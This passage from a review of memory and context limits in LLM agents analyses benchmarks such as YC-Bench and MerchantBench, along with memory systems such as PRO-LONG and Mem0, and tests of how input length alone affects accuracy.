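| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.66 | 59.46 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
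| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.74 | 29.42 | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.73 | 42.32 | 53.3% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.56 | 16.71 | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.47 | 24.69 | 40.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.99 | 23.96 | 10.6% | 17.8% |

Under ReAct, Sol was active on almost every turn even in its quietest month, while Kimi K2.6 fell to about one turn in ten. Both had the same rule for cutting their history, so the rule alone can't explain Kimi's inactivity. Sol also made about six times as many tool calls as Kimi (7,257 against 1,228), so it probably lost more of its history. This doesn't show that losing history is harmless, because an agent that stops working also stops producing text. Inactivity therefore reduces truncation, and may also result from it.

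On average, agents finished with 53.3% more under Hermes. Qwen3.7-Max accounts for much of this gain, and its three Hermes runs varied widely. Without it, the average advantage is still large, at about 36%.

Memory is only one possible reason. The ReAct agents also had a memory document they could read and rewrite, so both groups had external memory. Hermes supplied code, planning tools and skills as well as memory. Opus 4.8 called the memory tool 261 times over three runs but gained only 11.5%. Kimi K2.6 created a skill in every run but earned slightly less than under ReAct. How often an agent saves something is evidently a poor measure of how much its memory helps.

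Hermes also left the agents with more money but did not make them more consistently active. Averaged over the eight models, activity in the quietest month was 42.9% under ReAct and 39.4% under Hermes. Some inactivity may be harmless, since a well-stocked store needs less attention. But the three people who took the same test, none of whom had run an online store before, stayed active throughout and finished with an average of 217,610 yuan, more than three and a half times the best model's figure. Hermes most likely improved what the agents did when they acted, but had little effect on their tendency to stop acting.

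At least one run did collapse. On day 104, Kimi K2.6 under Hermes concluded that its store could not recover, although it still had workable options. It then took no action in the store on 355 of its remaining 523 turns. MerchantBench classes this as a failure to keep to the goal, but it is also a lasting loss of purposeful behaviour. The collapse began with a false conclusion, and a larger window would have helped only if it had contained information that led the agent to revise that conclusion.

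Memory can also preserve an error. In one Hermes run, Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more shoppers to the remaining ones, although demand for each product was actually independent. The agent kept shrinking its range, from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It acted consistently on its false belief, so this was a bad strategy rather than a coherence collapse, and forgetting the belief might even have helped.

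Qwen3.7-Max made a mistake that was more clearly a memory failure. On day 282, with 83 days left in the simulation, it misremembered the last day as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its store. It detected the error only when the simulation continued past day 285. If the false date had been day 365 and the real one much later, nothing in the store would have corrected the error for months.

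## YC-Bench: do agents that take notes do better?

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a summary every day and never opened any of them again. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by showing the agent its notes at every turn. The paper reports that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, which is the best evidence from the business simulations that memory matters. But the evidence comes from comparing different models, and some agents broke rules they had just written down and did badly.

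### A year of contracts and two bad clients

The agent runs a start-up for one simulated year, with $200,000 and a fixed staff of eight. It picks contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and advances the simulation to the next event, such as a payday or the point where a task is a quarter done. Finished tasks bring in money but also raise the salary of everyone who worked on them, so the payroll keeps growing. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

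The harness keeps only the latest 20 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 34 notes per run, or 5.6 per 100 turns, which implies runs of about 600 turns. By the end of a run, it could see roughly 3% of its history. Anything the agent writes on its scratchpad goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads on every call, and stays there until the agent overwrites it.

About two of the six clients are adversarial. They pay well, but once the agent accepts one of their tasks, the simulation at least triples the work. Suppose the whole team completes 30 units an hour and an 800-unit task is due in 60 working hours. The team would finish it in about 27 hours for an honest client, but for an adversarial one the task would grow to 2,400 units and take 80 hours, missing the deadline. The agent has to infer from such failures which clients to avoid. It also benefits from returning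 to honest clients, because building trust with them can cut the work on later tasks by up to half.

An agent that handles one task at a time, and takes a turn at each quarter mark, gets through about five tasks in 20 turns. The lesson from a failed task soon leaves the context window unless the agent writes it down. YC-Bench calls the scratchpad the only way to keep information after it leaves the window. That is a little too strong, because the "client history" command lists each client's successes and failures, and the system prompt tells the agent to check it, so an agent with no notes could have looked up the bad clients.

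### Notes and final funds

Twelve models ran the company three times each. The funds below are averages from the project page of He and colleagues, and the other columns come from their paper. (For Grok, the paper gives $14,000 instead of $25,000, which leaves it last either way.)

| Model | Final funds | Notes per 100 turns | Commands per turn | Inspections per task accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
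| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27M | 5.6 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21M | 2.7 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00M | 10.6 | 2.63 | 1.43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $409K | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394K | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203K | 0.9 | 2.16 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138K | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104K | 4.6 | 2.01 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91K | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
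| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66K | 0.0 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39K | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25K | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The three richest models all wrote notes fairly often, and the notes plausibly helped them. The models recorded that some tasks had grown after they accepted them, and made a rule never to work for those clients again. On average, they accepted adversarial tasks at a quarter of the rate of the next best model. In two-thirds of all runs, the scratchpad contained no list of clients to avoid.

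Notes per 100 turns and final funds have a rank correlation of 0.66. This measure compares only the order of the models, and tied models share the average of their ranks. The approximate method used earlier for Vending-Bench gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.89. Without the top three models, the correlation falls to 0.33 and its interval easily includes zero. Removing the extremes tends to weaken any correlation, so the lower figure doesn't refute the claim that agents that take notes do better, but it does mean that most of the evidence comes from three successful models that wrote a lot.

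It is also hard to establish a "strongest predictor" with only twelve models. Notes have the highest rank correlation with final funds, at 0.66, followed by commands per turn (0.57), inspections per accepted task (0.32) and the number of tasks under way at once (0.23). But the gap between 0.66 and 0.57 is far too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. These correlations can be calculated from the figures published by He and colleagues, who do not report them.

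Counting notes per turn could have distorted the result, because GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano ran for thousands of turns and did nothing in most of them. Counting notes per command instead gives about 0.60, so idle turns don't explain the link.

### Why the link does not show that notes help

A more capable model may write better notes and also run a better company for other reasons. GPT-5.4 wrote 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, wrote almost none and earned far less. The smaller models are probably also worse at estimating deadlines, and a full scratchpad wouldn't fix that. Even the useful notes about bad clients depended on the agent first noticing that the work had grown.

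Agents failed many tasks despite having access to the information they needed. For seven of the eleven models in the analysis of failed tasks, a substantial share of the failures came from assigning the wrong employees or spreading employees over too many tasks. The agent could look up the amount of work and each employee's speed, so it only had to divide one by the other.

Bad clients are a better candidate for a memory failure, since He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to them. (Their results table has 14 bankruptcies, and no whole number of those makes 47%, so the figure is best read as "about half".) But half the models accepted adversarial tasks more often than those tasks' 32% share of the market would predict. An agent that remembered nothing about its clients and picked at random would have ended up near 32%, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the excess. The high pay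 probably attracted these agents, though a note might have held them back.

Among the successful models, taking more notes was not associated with earning more. GLM-5 finished just behind Opus 4.6, which wrote twice as many notes per turn, and ahead of GPT-5.4, which wrote four times as many. Kimi-K2.5 hardly wrote anything and finished with four times as much money as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote over seven times as often.

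YC-Bench can't show whether notes help because it didn't run the same model with and without a scratchpad. Other studies have made such comparisons with added memory systems. The only competitor without notes in YC-Bench was a simple program that always chose the best-paid task and assigned everyone to it. The program went bankrupt in all three runs, but it also ignored the record of past failures, so its losses can't be attributed to the lack of a scratchpad.

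### Keeping 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns

He and colleagues did vary the size of the context window, which tests forgetting more directly. They ran four models three times each with 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns of history.

Three of the four models did best with 30 turns and got sharply worse with more. GPT-5.4 Mini earned 123% more with 30 turns than with 20, and Gemini 3 Flash earned 27% more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30, it issued fewer commands per turn and never learned to accept, assign and start a task in a single action, so it completed over 60% fewer tasks.

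The gains from 20 to 30 turns are consistent with forgetting. The models that gained, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 0.2 notes per 100 turns, so they depended on the window for nearly all their information about the past. GPT-5.4 wrote the most notes and gained nothing from a larger window. But if forgetting had been the only problem, 50 turns should have been at least as good as 30.

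He and colleagues suggest that as an agent's history grows, its efficiency at each turn falls faster than its decisions improve. GPT-5.4's behaviour supports this but doesn't explain why it happens. The length itself may make the agent less efficient. The agent may also copy its own habits, since a larger window keeps in view for longer the clumsy early turns when it issued only one command per turn. That would resemble self-conditioning, except that the agent would be repeating an inefficient routine instead of an error.

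With only three runs per setting, chance could have a large effect on the results. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged $138,000, and one of the three runs finishing about $500,000 richer would account for its entire gain. If the window size made no difference and each model's best setting were random, at least three of the four models would still share a best setting about one time in five. Every model got worse beyond its best setting, but no setting can beat the best one, so only the size of the drop is informative.

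The result is still hard to explain with any simple account of memory limits. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse as its window grew. In YC-Bench, a slightly larger window seems to have helped some agents, and a much larger one seems to have hurt them. Forgetting and a long history may both harm agents, and which does more harm may depend on the model.

### Rules written, followed and broken

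Claude Opus 4.6 used its scratchpad much as He and colleagues intended. In its first ten turns or so, it worked out how the simulation behaved. By about turn 20, just before the harness started dropping history, it had written down a routine of one task at a time. It had flagged the bad clients by about turn 25, and from then on it tracked its success with each client. Even so, in its weakest run, which ended with $750,000, it accepted a task in August from a client on its own blacklist. That lapse explains little of the shortfall, because the same run included nine failures on harder tasks from honest clients.

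In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rules one turn after writing them. At turn 7, it wrote that the team's total speed must be enough to finish the work before the deadline, and that it should do one task at a time. At turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Over the run, it averaged more than seven tasks at once, with a peak of 16.

Both of Sonnet's rules were sound. Employees divide their time among all the tasks they are assigned to, and each task's deadline starts running when the agent accepts it. If the team in the earlier example takes on four ordinary tasks together, each gets 7.5 units an hour and needs about 107 hours, so all four miss their 60-hour deadlines. If the agent accepts each task only after finishing the previous one, each takes 27 hours and succeeds.

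Forgetting cannot explain what happened at turn 8, because the harness had not yet dropped anything and the rules were in both the system prompt and the recent history. Sonnet may have broken one of its two rules because it conflicted with an instruction in the system prompt to run several tasks concurrently when possible. But Sonnet also ignored its rule about deadlines, which nothing in the prompt contradicted.

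Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left but kept accepting hopeless work. With six days of money left, it took a task from Vanguard ML, a client whose tasks it had never completed successfully. It also left a task from March unfinished and uncancelled for 81 days, until it went bankrupt. He et al. call this "aware inaction". The label fits the neglected task better than the Vanguard ML task, because the warning they quote from Grok's notes is about a different client, Equinox. Grok may have had no note about Vanguard ML, though it could still have checked the client's history. They also say Grok issued the fewest commands per turn of any model, but three others in their table issued fewer.

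Gemini 3 Flash made about two notes per run and repeated the same four steps throughout: accept a task, assign all eight employees, start work, advance the clock. It accepted 12 tasks from adversarial clients and failed every one. Its poor memory lost it money but did not lead to a collapse, because it completed enough work for honest clients to cover the losses. It never went bankrupt and came fifth.

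Later Claude models have done much better. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with $1.71 million, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark scores. In July, the newsletter reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had reached $1.16 million, about eleven times Sonnet 4.6's result, but ranked only ninth of 28 models. The scores alone don't show whether these models take better notes or are better at acting on them.

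### Models that can state the rule they are breaking

The gap between knowing a rule and following it also appears in ordinary conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then moved on to other questions. They scored answers after 3 to 12 turns, when the rule was still well within the context window. Whenever an answer broke the rule, they asked the model, in a copy of the same conversation, to list its active instructions.

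Of 875 answers, 79 failed, and in 70 of those cases (88.6%) the model could state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures. Among the other 32, the model could state the rule in 27 (84.4%). Zhu and Yuan conclude that most failures come from not applying a rule, and that retrieving the rule's text will not be enough to fix them.

That share may be too high, because an answer also failed if it followed the rule but did not properly answer the question. Zhu and Yuan scored rule-following and answer quality separately in an audit of 70 answers. Their percentages convert to 30 failures, 17 of which broke no rule. In the 13 cases where a model broke the rule, it could state the rule in only three.

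The recall question is also an imperfect test. In ten cases in the audit, a model followed a rule it did not state when asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once refused to reveal its instructions while obeying them. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it has forgotten it.

A further test by Zhu and Yuan avoids most of these problems. They excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only rules that a program could check, and extended the conversations to 50 turns. At that depth, 7 of 72 answers broke the rule, and in all seven cases the model could state it. Five of those cases required the model to count something within its own answer. A model may be able to state the required word count and still lose count while writing, which is a limit of skill and has little to do with memory or obedience.

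Agents can also rely too heavily on notes. After a user had changed or cancelled a rule, models given only the conversation followed the old rule in 1 of 35 answers. When Zhu and Yuan added an outdated list of active rules to the input, this rose to 26 of 35.

### Telling a missing note from an unused one

A note is missing if the fact was in neither the context window nor the scratchpad when the agent made the mistake, and unused if the fact was in either one and the agent acted against it. An experimenter needs the model's full input at each step to tell which happened, as with the false beliefs in Vending-Bench.

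Of Sonnet's 17 failed tasks in YC-Bench, more seem to have come from notes it didn't follow than from notes it never wrote. Seven would have succeeded if it had assigned all eight employees, and it had already written rules that would have prevented this mistake. About two failed because it accepted work from adversarial clients again, having never recorded the pattern.

If the agent still errs when given the right note just before it acts, as suggested above for Vending-Bench, we can rule out a missing note as the cause. A success is harder to interpret, because the note might have been missing before, or it might have been present but had too little influence. Zhu and Yuan found that repeating the rule fully restored compliance in 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed cases and in at least two-thirds of every other model's, even though the models could usually state the rule already.

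The two faults also need different repairs. A harness could make up for missing notes by automatically adding every failed client to the scratchpad. If the agent doesn't use its notes, the harness could apply Sonnet's own formula and reject any task that the available employees could not finish in time.

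## Adding a memory system: when does it help?

YC-Bench compares different models. A cleaner test is to keep the model fixed and change only its memory. Five studies from 2026 do this in different ways, and some of the gains are large. In one dungeon game, a complete log roughly doubled the average score. In other cases from the same studies, the change in memory made no difference or made results worse.

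External memory fails when notes are not written, not read, wrong or out of date, and a memory system usually fixes only some of these four faults. Saving everything records the facts but doesn't make the agent look for them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unread summaries in Vending-Bench showed. If the agent is shown every note at every step, it also sees the outdated ones.

### A second agent keeps the record

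In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move both the writing and the reading of memory from the agent that does the work to a second agent. This second agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, follows the task and works in two phases at every step.

In the first phase, this memory agent updates its record. It reads the task description, the eight most recent messages and the current record, then returns a list of edits, which the harness applies. One part of the record holds facts that should stay true during the task, such as requirements, file paths and verified details about a customer. Another holds attempts and their results, so a command that failed at step 12 is still recorded at step 40. The memory agent also keeps a note, never shown to the acting agent, on progress and open problems. It can delete any outdated entry.

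In the second phase, the memory agent reads the updated record and the recent messages, then either writes a short reminder or does nothing. The harness adds the reminder to the acting agent's next call only. The memory agent is supposed to leave planning to the acting agent and not repeat what is already in view.

In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, but the acting agent's lookup showed Regular status. The acting agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the acting agent to rely on the verified record.

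### Reminders, or the whole record?

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks on a computer's command line and checks the results with hidden tests. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 32 of 85 tasks alone and 39 with the memory agent. On τ²-Bench, it went from 153 of 278 to 172. When Opus 4.6 did the acting as well, the gains shrank to two tasks on Terminal-Bench and seven on τ²-Bench, with none at all for the airline. (These counts and those below come from the published percentages.)

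The agents attempted each τ²-Bench task only once per setting, so chance could have affected the scores. Sonnet's gain of seven tasks on Terminal-Bench is significant at the 5% level only if adding the memory agent made it fail at most one task that it would otherwise have passed. The gain on τ²-Bench is about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. Because both sets used the same tasks, the evidence is probably somewhat stronger than that figure suggests. The memory agent probably does help Sonnet, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

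Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and reran τ²-Bench with Sonnet. They also tried Mem0, a widely used memory library that stores facts and retrieves those that best match a query.

| What Sonnet 4.5 receives | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 114) | Telecom (of 114) | Total (of 278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| A reminder when the memory agent chooses | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
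| The whole record at every step | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| A reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| Advice from a second agent with no record | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |
| Search results from Mem0 | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 |

Showing the agent the whole record helped less than giving it selective reminders, even though the record contained everything the reminders could draw on. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs help picking out what matters now. This is plausible, but the two approaches differ by only seven tasks, well under one standard error. The full system's retail score also differs by two tasks between the main results and this comparison.

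Being able to skip reminders made almost no difference to the number of tasks passed. An agent that received a reminder at every step passed one more task than an agent that received them selectively. Wu and colleagues prefer selective reminders because they score highest on an average that weights each domain equally, so that one airline task counts for more than two retail tasks. If the results in the table support any conclusion, it is that a short, targeted reminder works better than the full record, whether or not the reminder comes at every step.

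The result in the fifth row is harder to attribute to memory. An adviser that kept no record, and saw only the task description and recent messages, raised the total almost as much as the full system did. It hurt results in the airline domain but beat the full system by ten tasks in telecom. Opus 4.6 is the stronger model on both benchmarks, so some of Sonnet's gain may come from having a better model review its work. The much smaller gains when Opus assisted Opus support this explanation.

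A weak memory agent can lower performance, but training can make it useful. Wu and colleagues also paired a frozen 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 27-billion-parameter one as its memory agent. Before training, the smaller model lowered the average reward on a set of terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, partly on examples from a prompted memory agent, it raised the reward to 0.734, and the pair passed three more Terminal-Bench tasks than the larger model alone.

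### Had the facts gone, or did the agent neglect them?

Wu and colleagues read through the runs and found that reminders helped when they brought back something the acting agent "previously saw but no longer uses". In one terminal task, the agent had to write a pattern that recognises internet addresses, and it was reminded that its latest version broke a requirement in the task. In another, the agent kept repeating a failing file edit until a reminder supplied a workaround. Many of the useful reminders in τ²-Bench came just before an action that would change a customer's account.

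The phrase fits forgetting, length degradation and neglect equally well. In neglect, the agent gives too little weight to a fact it could easily find. Wu and colleagues call all of these "behavioral state decay" and say explicitly that the information may still be in the context window. A reminder would help in every case because it briefly restates the fact at the end of the input, just before the agent acts.

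The adviser without a record had only the task description and the last eight messages, which the acting agent could almost certainly still see. If it could rescue nearly as many tasks as the full system, many of Sonnet's failures probably did not involve a fact that had left the context window. The failure involving the airline customer's false claim looks more like poor judgement about which source to trust.

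That leaves length degradation and plain neglect as possible explanations, and the experiment doesn't separate them. If length degradation were the cause, the same reminder should help less in a short conversation, where the fact is easy to find, but Wu and colleagues did not vary the length of the history. Their results therefore support the idea that agents fail to use what they know, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6's actions didn't match its rules in YC-Bench. They don't show that memory limits are the reason.

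### Storing the current state instead of the history

A memory can also store the current state, so that the model doesn't need to read the history. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) compares this with reading the full log. The log records events that grant, withdraw or restore a service's permissions, such as permission to write to a database. Some permissions expire, and a withdrawal from a senior source overrides a grant from a junior one. The model must determine whether a given service may act now. The two logs in each test pair differ only in the order or one detail of the deciding events but have opposite right answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

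The paper defines a model's operational horizon as the shortest log at which the model does better with the explicit state than with the full log, by a margin fixed before the runs. For logs longer than that, explicit state continues to work better than a long context.

| Model | Events in log | Accuracy from full log | Accuracy from explicit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
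| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

For gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the horizon is about 1,024 events. At 256 events, it scored 0.04 higher with the state than with the log, which fell short of the margin. At 1,024, the lead was 0.12 in one set of runs and 0.09 in a second. The 14B model scored 0.83 after eight events but no better than guessing at 256. Below its horizon, a strong model can use the log as its memory, although at 1,024 events the log took about 20 times as many tokens as the state.

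Forgetting can't explain the low scores, because every event was in the input. The models were either using a long text badly or failing to work out the current state from the changes. Guo and Guo found that two Qwen models did worse when events about other services were added, but adding changes to the permission in question made little difference. This suggests that the problem was the length of the text.

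Showing a model the full log alongside the correct explicit state moved its answers back towards what it would have said from the log alone. The extra history made the answers worse even though the correct state was available. This is a more direct sign than Wu and colleagues' seven tasks that showing a model everything can be worse than showing it only what it needs.

Models were bad at keeping the state themselves. Guo and Guo asked the 14B model to maintain a list of current permissions in up to 256 tokens and to rewrite it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. Its final lists used only 171 tokens on average, so it had room left, but only 8 of 80 lists mentioned the permission in question. The model had dropped entries that looked inactive and never restored them. A larger budget would not have prevented this, because the loss came from how the model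 rewrote its notes.

The same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 individual events correctly. Guo and Guo therefore had the model interpret each event and a program apply the rules, which produced the 0.80 in the table. When two models had to apply the correctly interpreted updates themselves, they scored 0.59 and 0.58. These lower scores reflect a failure to track state, which would look like a memory failure to anyone who saw only the final answer.

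A program can keep the state only if someone knows how each event changes it. This works for a shop's stock, because deliveries add bottles and sales remove them, but there is no such rule for deciding when a supplier has become untrustworthy. Guo and Guo also asked separate questions about a log that someone else had produced, so a collapse could not occur in their test. Their results do show that a long history can mislead a model about the present, which might start a collapse.

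### Saving everything and searching it

Searching a complete history fails if the search ignores time. Suppose a permission has changed *m* times, and a memory keeps *b* lines about it, chosen for how well their wording matches the question. Guo and Guo prove that on pairs of logs that differ only in the order of the last two changes, the average error is at least

1/2 − *b* / (*m* − 1)

With 41 changes and four retained lines, the error rate is 0.5 − 4/40, or 40%, even for a reader that makes no mistakes of its own. The reader can tell the two logs apart only if the memory happens to keep a deciding line, and otherwise has to guess. Keeping an explicit state, with the latest valid event for each permission, avoids the problem. Searching the full log also avoids it if the search has access to which lines the answer depends on. At 256 events, such a search did as well as the explicit state.

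Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, let the agent write its own searches. The harness appends every action and its result to a text file, which the agent examines with search commands and short programs. They compared this with the same coding agent without the log, though that agent could still write notes to files. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that do not explain their rules. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. The log raised the score by an average of 18 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Over five runs, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it.

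In the one experiment that bears directly on forgetting, Fox and colleagues cut the amount of context GPT-5.5 could accumulate from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. If forgetting is the problem, this should hurt an agent that has no other way to recover what it loses, but have little effect on an agent with a complete log. The results fit that prediction. The score fell with each reduction when the agent had no log, but with the log it was 44.3% at the smallest setting and 41.2% at the largest. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed the same pattern. Cutting its context from a million tokens to 100,000 lowered its score by more than five points without the log and by at most 0.3 points with it. Fox and colleagues ran the smaller settings only once each and saw large differences between runs, so the experiment needs repeating, but it is still the best evidence in these studies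 that losing old text harms an agent.

GPT-5.5 needed more than read access to benefit from the saved log. When it could only open and read the file, it scored 23.1%, about the same as with its full set of tools and no log. Search commands raised the score to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. The agent's own notes mattered much less. When the harness deleted them after every call, the score fell from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log and by about four points without it.

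The need for Python suggests that the log did more than restore forgotten facts. In one run, Fable 5 wrote a program that imitated the game, replayed every recorded action through it and looked for boards that came out wrong. It was using the log as test data, so the gain also reflects better reasoning about the rules. An agent with a perfect memory but no way to run calculations on it would presumably have gained less.

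### Who decides when to read

An agent that has to decide for itself when to consult its memory must notice that it lacks information. Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, describe an agent that posted a meeting notice on Slack and later had to react to it. By then, the message's reference had left the context. The memory system Mem0 had stored it but did not recall it, so the agent lacked the reference it needed to react.

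Zhuang and colleagues built a memory system that can retrieve memories without waiting for the main agent to ask. In a mode called Hooks, each memory has a condition in code that triggers it, so a note to run the tests before deploying appears whenever the agent is about to deploy. In a mode called Foresight, a separate agent predicts what the main agent will ask and fetches the answers in advance. On MCP-Persona, a benchmark of 173 tasks in simulated personal applications, Hooks scored 41.2% and Foresight 44.3%, while the best of six other memory systems scored 36.5%. The comparison didn't include an agent without memory, so it doesn't show how much any of these systems helps.

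In a smaller experiment, Zhuang and colleagues isolated the timing of reads by keeping two rival memory systems but forcing an extra search before actions that needed personal information. Mem0's score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, and the score of a memory system in DeepSeek's agent framework rose from 36.5% to 39.1%. The agents had been missing information that was already in the store. Both systems also took nearly twice as long, which is a reason not to search before every action.

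Mem0's success rate fell from 35.8% on early checkpoints to 23.6% on late ones. Hooks fell by only 0.7 points on the same checkpoints, so Mem0's decline probably isn't just because late checkpoints are harder. We would expect this difference if late steps depend more on facts that have left the context and Hooks is better at retrieving them.

### Tasks that do not need the past

A memory system can't help much when the agent can already see everything it needs. In two of the ARC-AGI-3 games, the current board shows most of the rules, and GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. In another, the agent moves two blocks through a maze and has to learn from its earlier moves how the blocks behave. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on that game in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

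Fox and colleagues found the same contrast in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five games in a row on the same dungeon, and PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next. In the first game, the log gave only a modest advantage. After five games, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while Kimi K3's was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. Agents with and without the log had the same number of attempts, so the gap between them doesn't come from having more chances at a high score.

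Even when a task requires old facts, an agent sometimes fails for another reason. Zhuang and colleagues tested agents on group travel planning, where later plans depended on earlier arrangements. The agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks, whichever memory system they used. They ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which may not have been capable of the planning itself.

Using a memory system also takes effort. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, the agent saves verified facts and then clears its context. Instructions alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA, a set of research questions, and from 34 to 46 correct answers on 150 harder ones. Qwen3-8B gained one point overall but lost five on the easiest questions, where there was little clutter to clear. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.9 points because it had four tools to use instead of two and couldn't reliably write correct calls for them. Clearing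 the context can also delete the history an agent needs to trace an earlier mistake.

Sonnet 4's gain is weak evidence that forgetting was the problem. The agent kept less of its history than before, so it may have done better because it had less to read or because its failed attempts were gone. On one of the harder questions, the ordinary agent settled on a wrong answer early and could not find the faulty step again among 42 search results, even though its full history was still in its context window.

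### The same rival in three papers

Three of these studies compare Mem0 with other systems, with very different results. In Wu and colleagues' test, it came within one task of their own system. Zhuang and colleagues ranked it seventh of eight on MCP-Persona, and Guo and Guo found it at or below chance on most kinds of permission question. Differences between the tasks explain some of this variation. Matching words works well for finding a customer's order number but poorly for finding which of several contradictory events came last, so Mem0 often returned outdated facts in the permission test. Zhu and Yuan's earlier experiment shows how harmful outdated information can be, since a stale list of rules made models follow cancelled instructions.

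Some of the reported gains may also reflect who ran the tests. In all five studies, the positive results come from researchers testing a system they had designed, which they knew how to set up better than a rival's. Guo and Guo guarded against this by writing down their hypotheses and thresholds beforehand, and they report the search method that equalled theirs. Fox and colleagues report that a more elaborate harness beat theirs with GPT-5.5, by 45.1% to 41.2%, though it used nearly six times as many tokens. The most reliable comparisons are between an agent with the memory system and the same agent without it, because there is no rival to set up badly. These comparisons still show large gains from PRO-LONG and smaller, less certain gains from reminders.

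## Long input with nothing missing: does length alone do harm?

Wu and colleagues never varied the length of Claude Sonnet 4.5's history, so they could not tell whether that length caused it to overlook facts. A direct test gives a model the same problem twice, once on its own and once with thousands of irrelevant tokens added, and checks that the model can still find every fact it needs. Models often do worse with the longer text. Small models did much worse in tests from 2025, while most of the recent models lose only a few points at moderate lengths. An agent whose harness truncates its history should therefore make more mistakes as its window fills, but length alone gives no reason to expect a sudden collapse hundreds of steps later.

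### The same problem, 30,000 tokens longer

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and Paul Graham essays in between. In the simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The other tasks are school maths with worked steps supplied (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval).

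In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, Mistral 7B copied 99% of the sum problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell from 68% to 2%. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly with or without the essays, while its accuracy at solving them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The largest loss was Llama's 85-point drop on the sums, but this is harder to interpret because its copying also got worse, by 17 points.

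The copying scores show that a model can find the facts when told to, but not that it looked for them while solving the problem, when it wasn't asked to copy anything. In one example with 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly worked out that *x*₂ was 100, then said three lines later that it could not continue without the value of *x*₂. This could be called poor reasoning or neglect, but the value was still in the context window.

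### Filler with nothing to read

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank space as filler. In a stricter version, they masked the filler so the model could not read it at all. The masked tokens still took up positions, so the evidence and the question were as far apart as before. In a further test, they put the blank space before the evidence and kept the evidence right next to the question.

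The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler. The last row is the average of the eight losses.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked tokens between | Blank space in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
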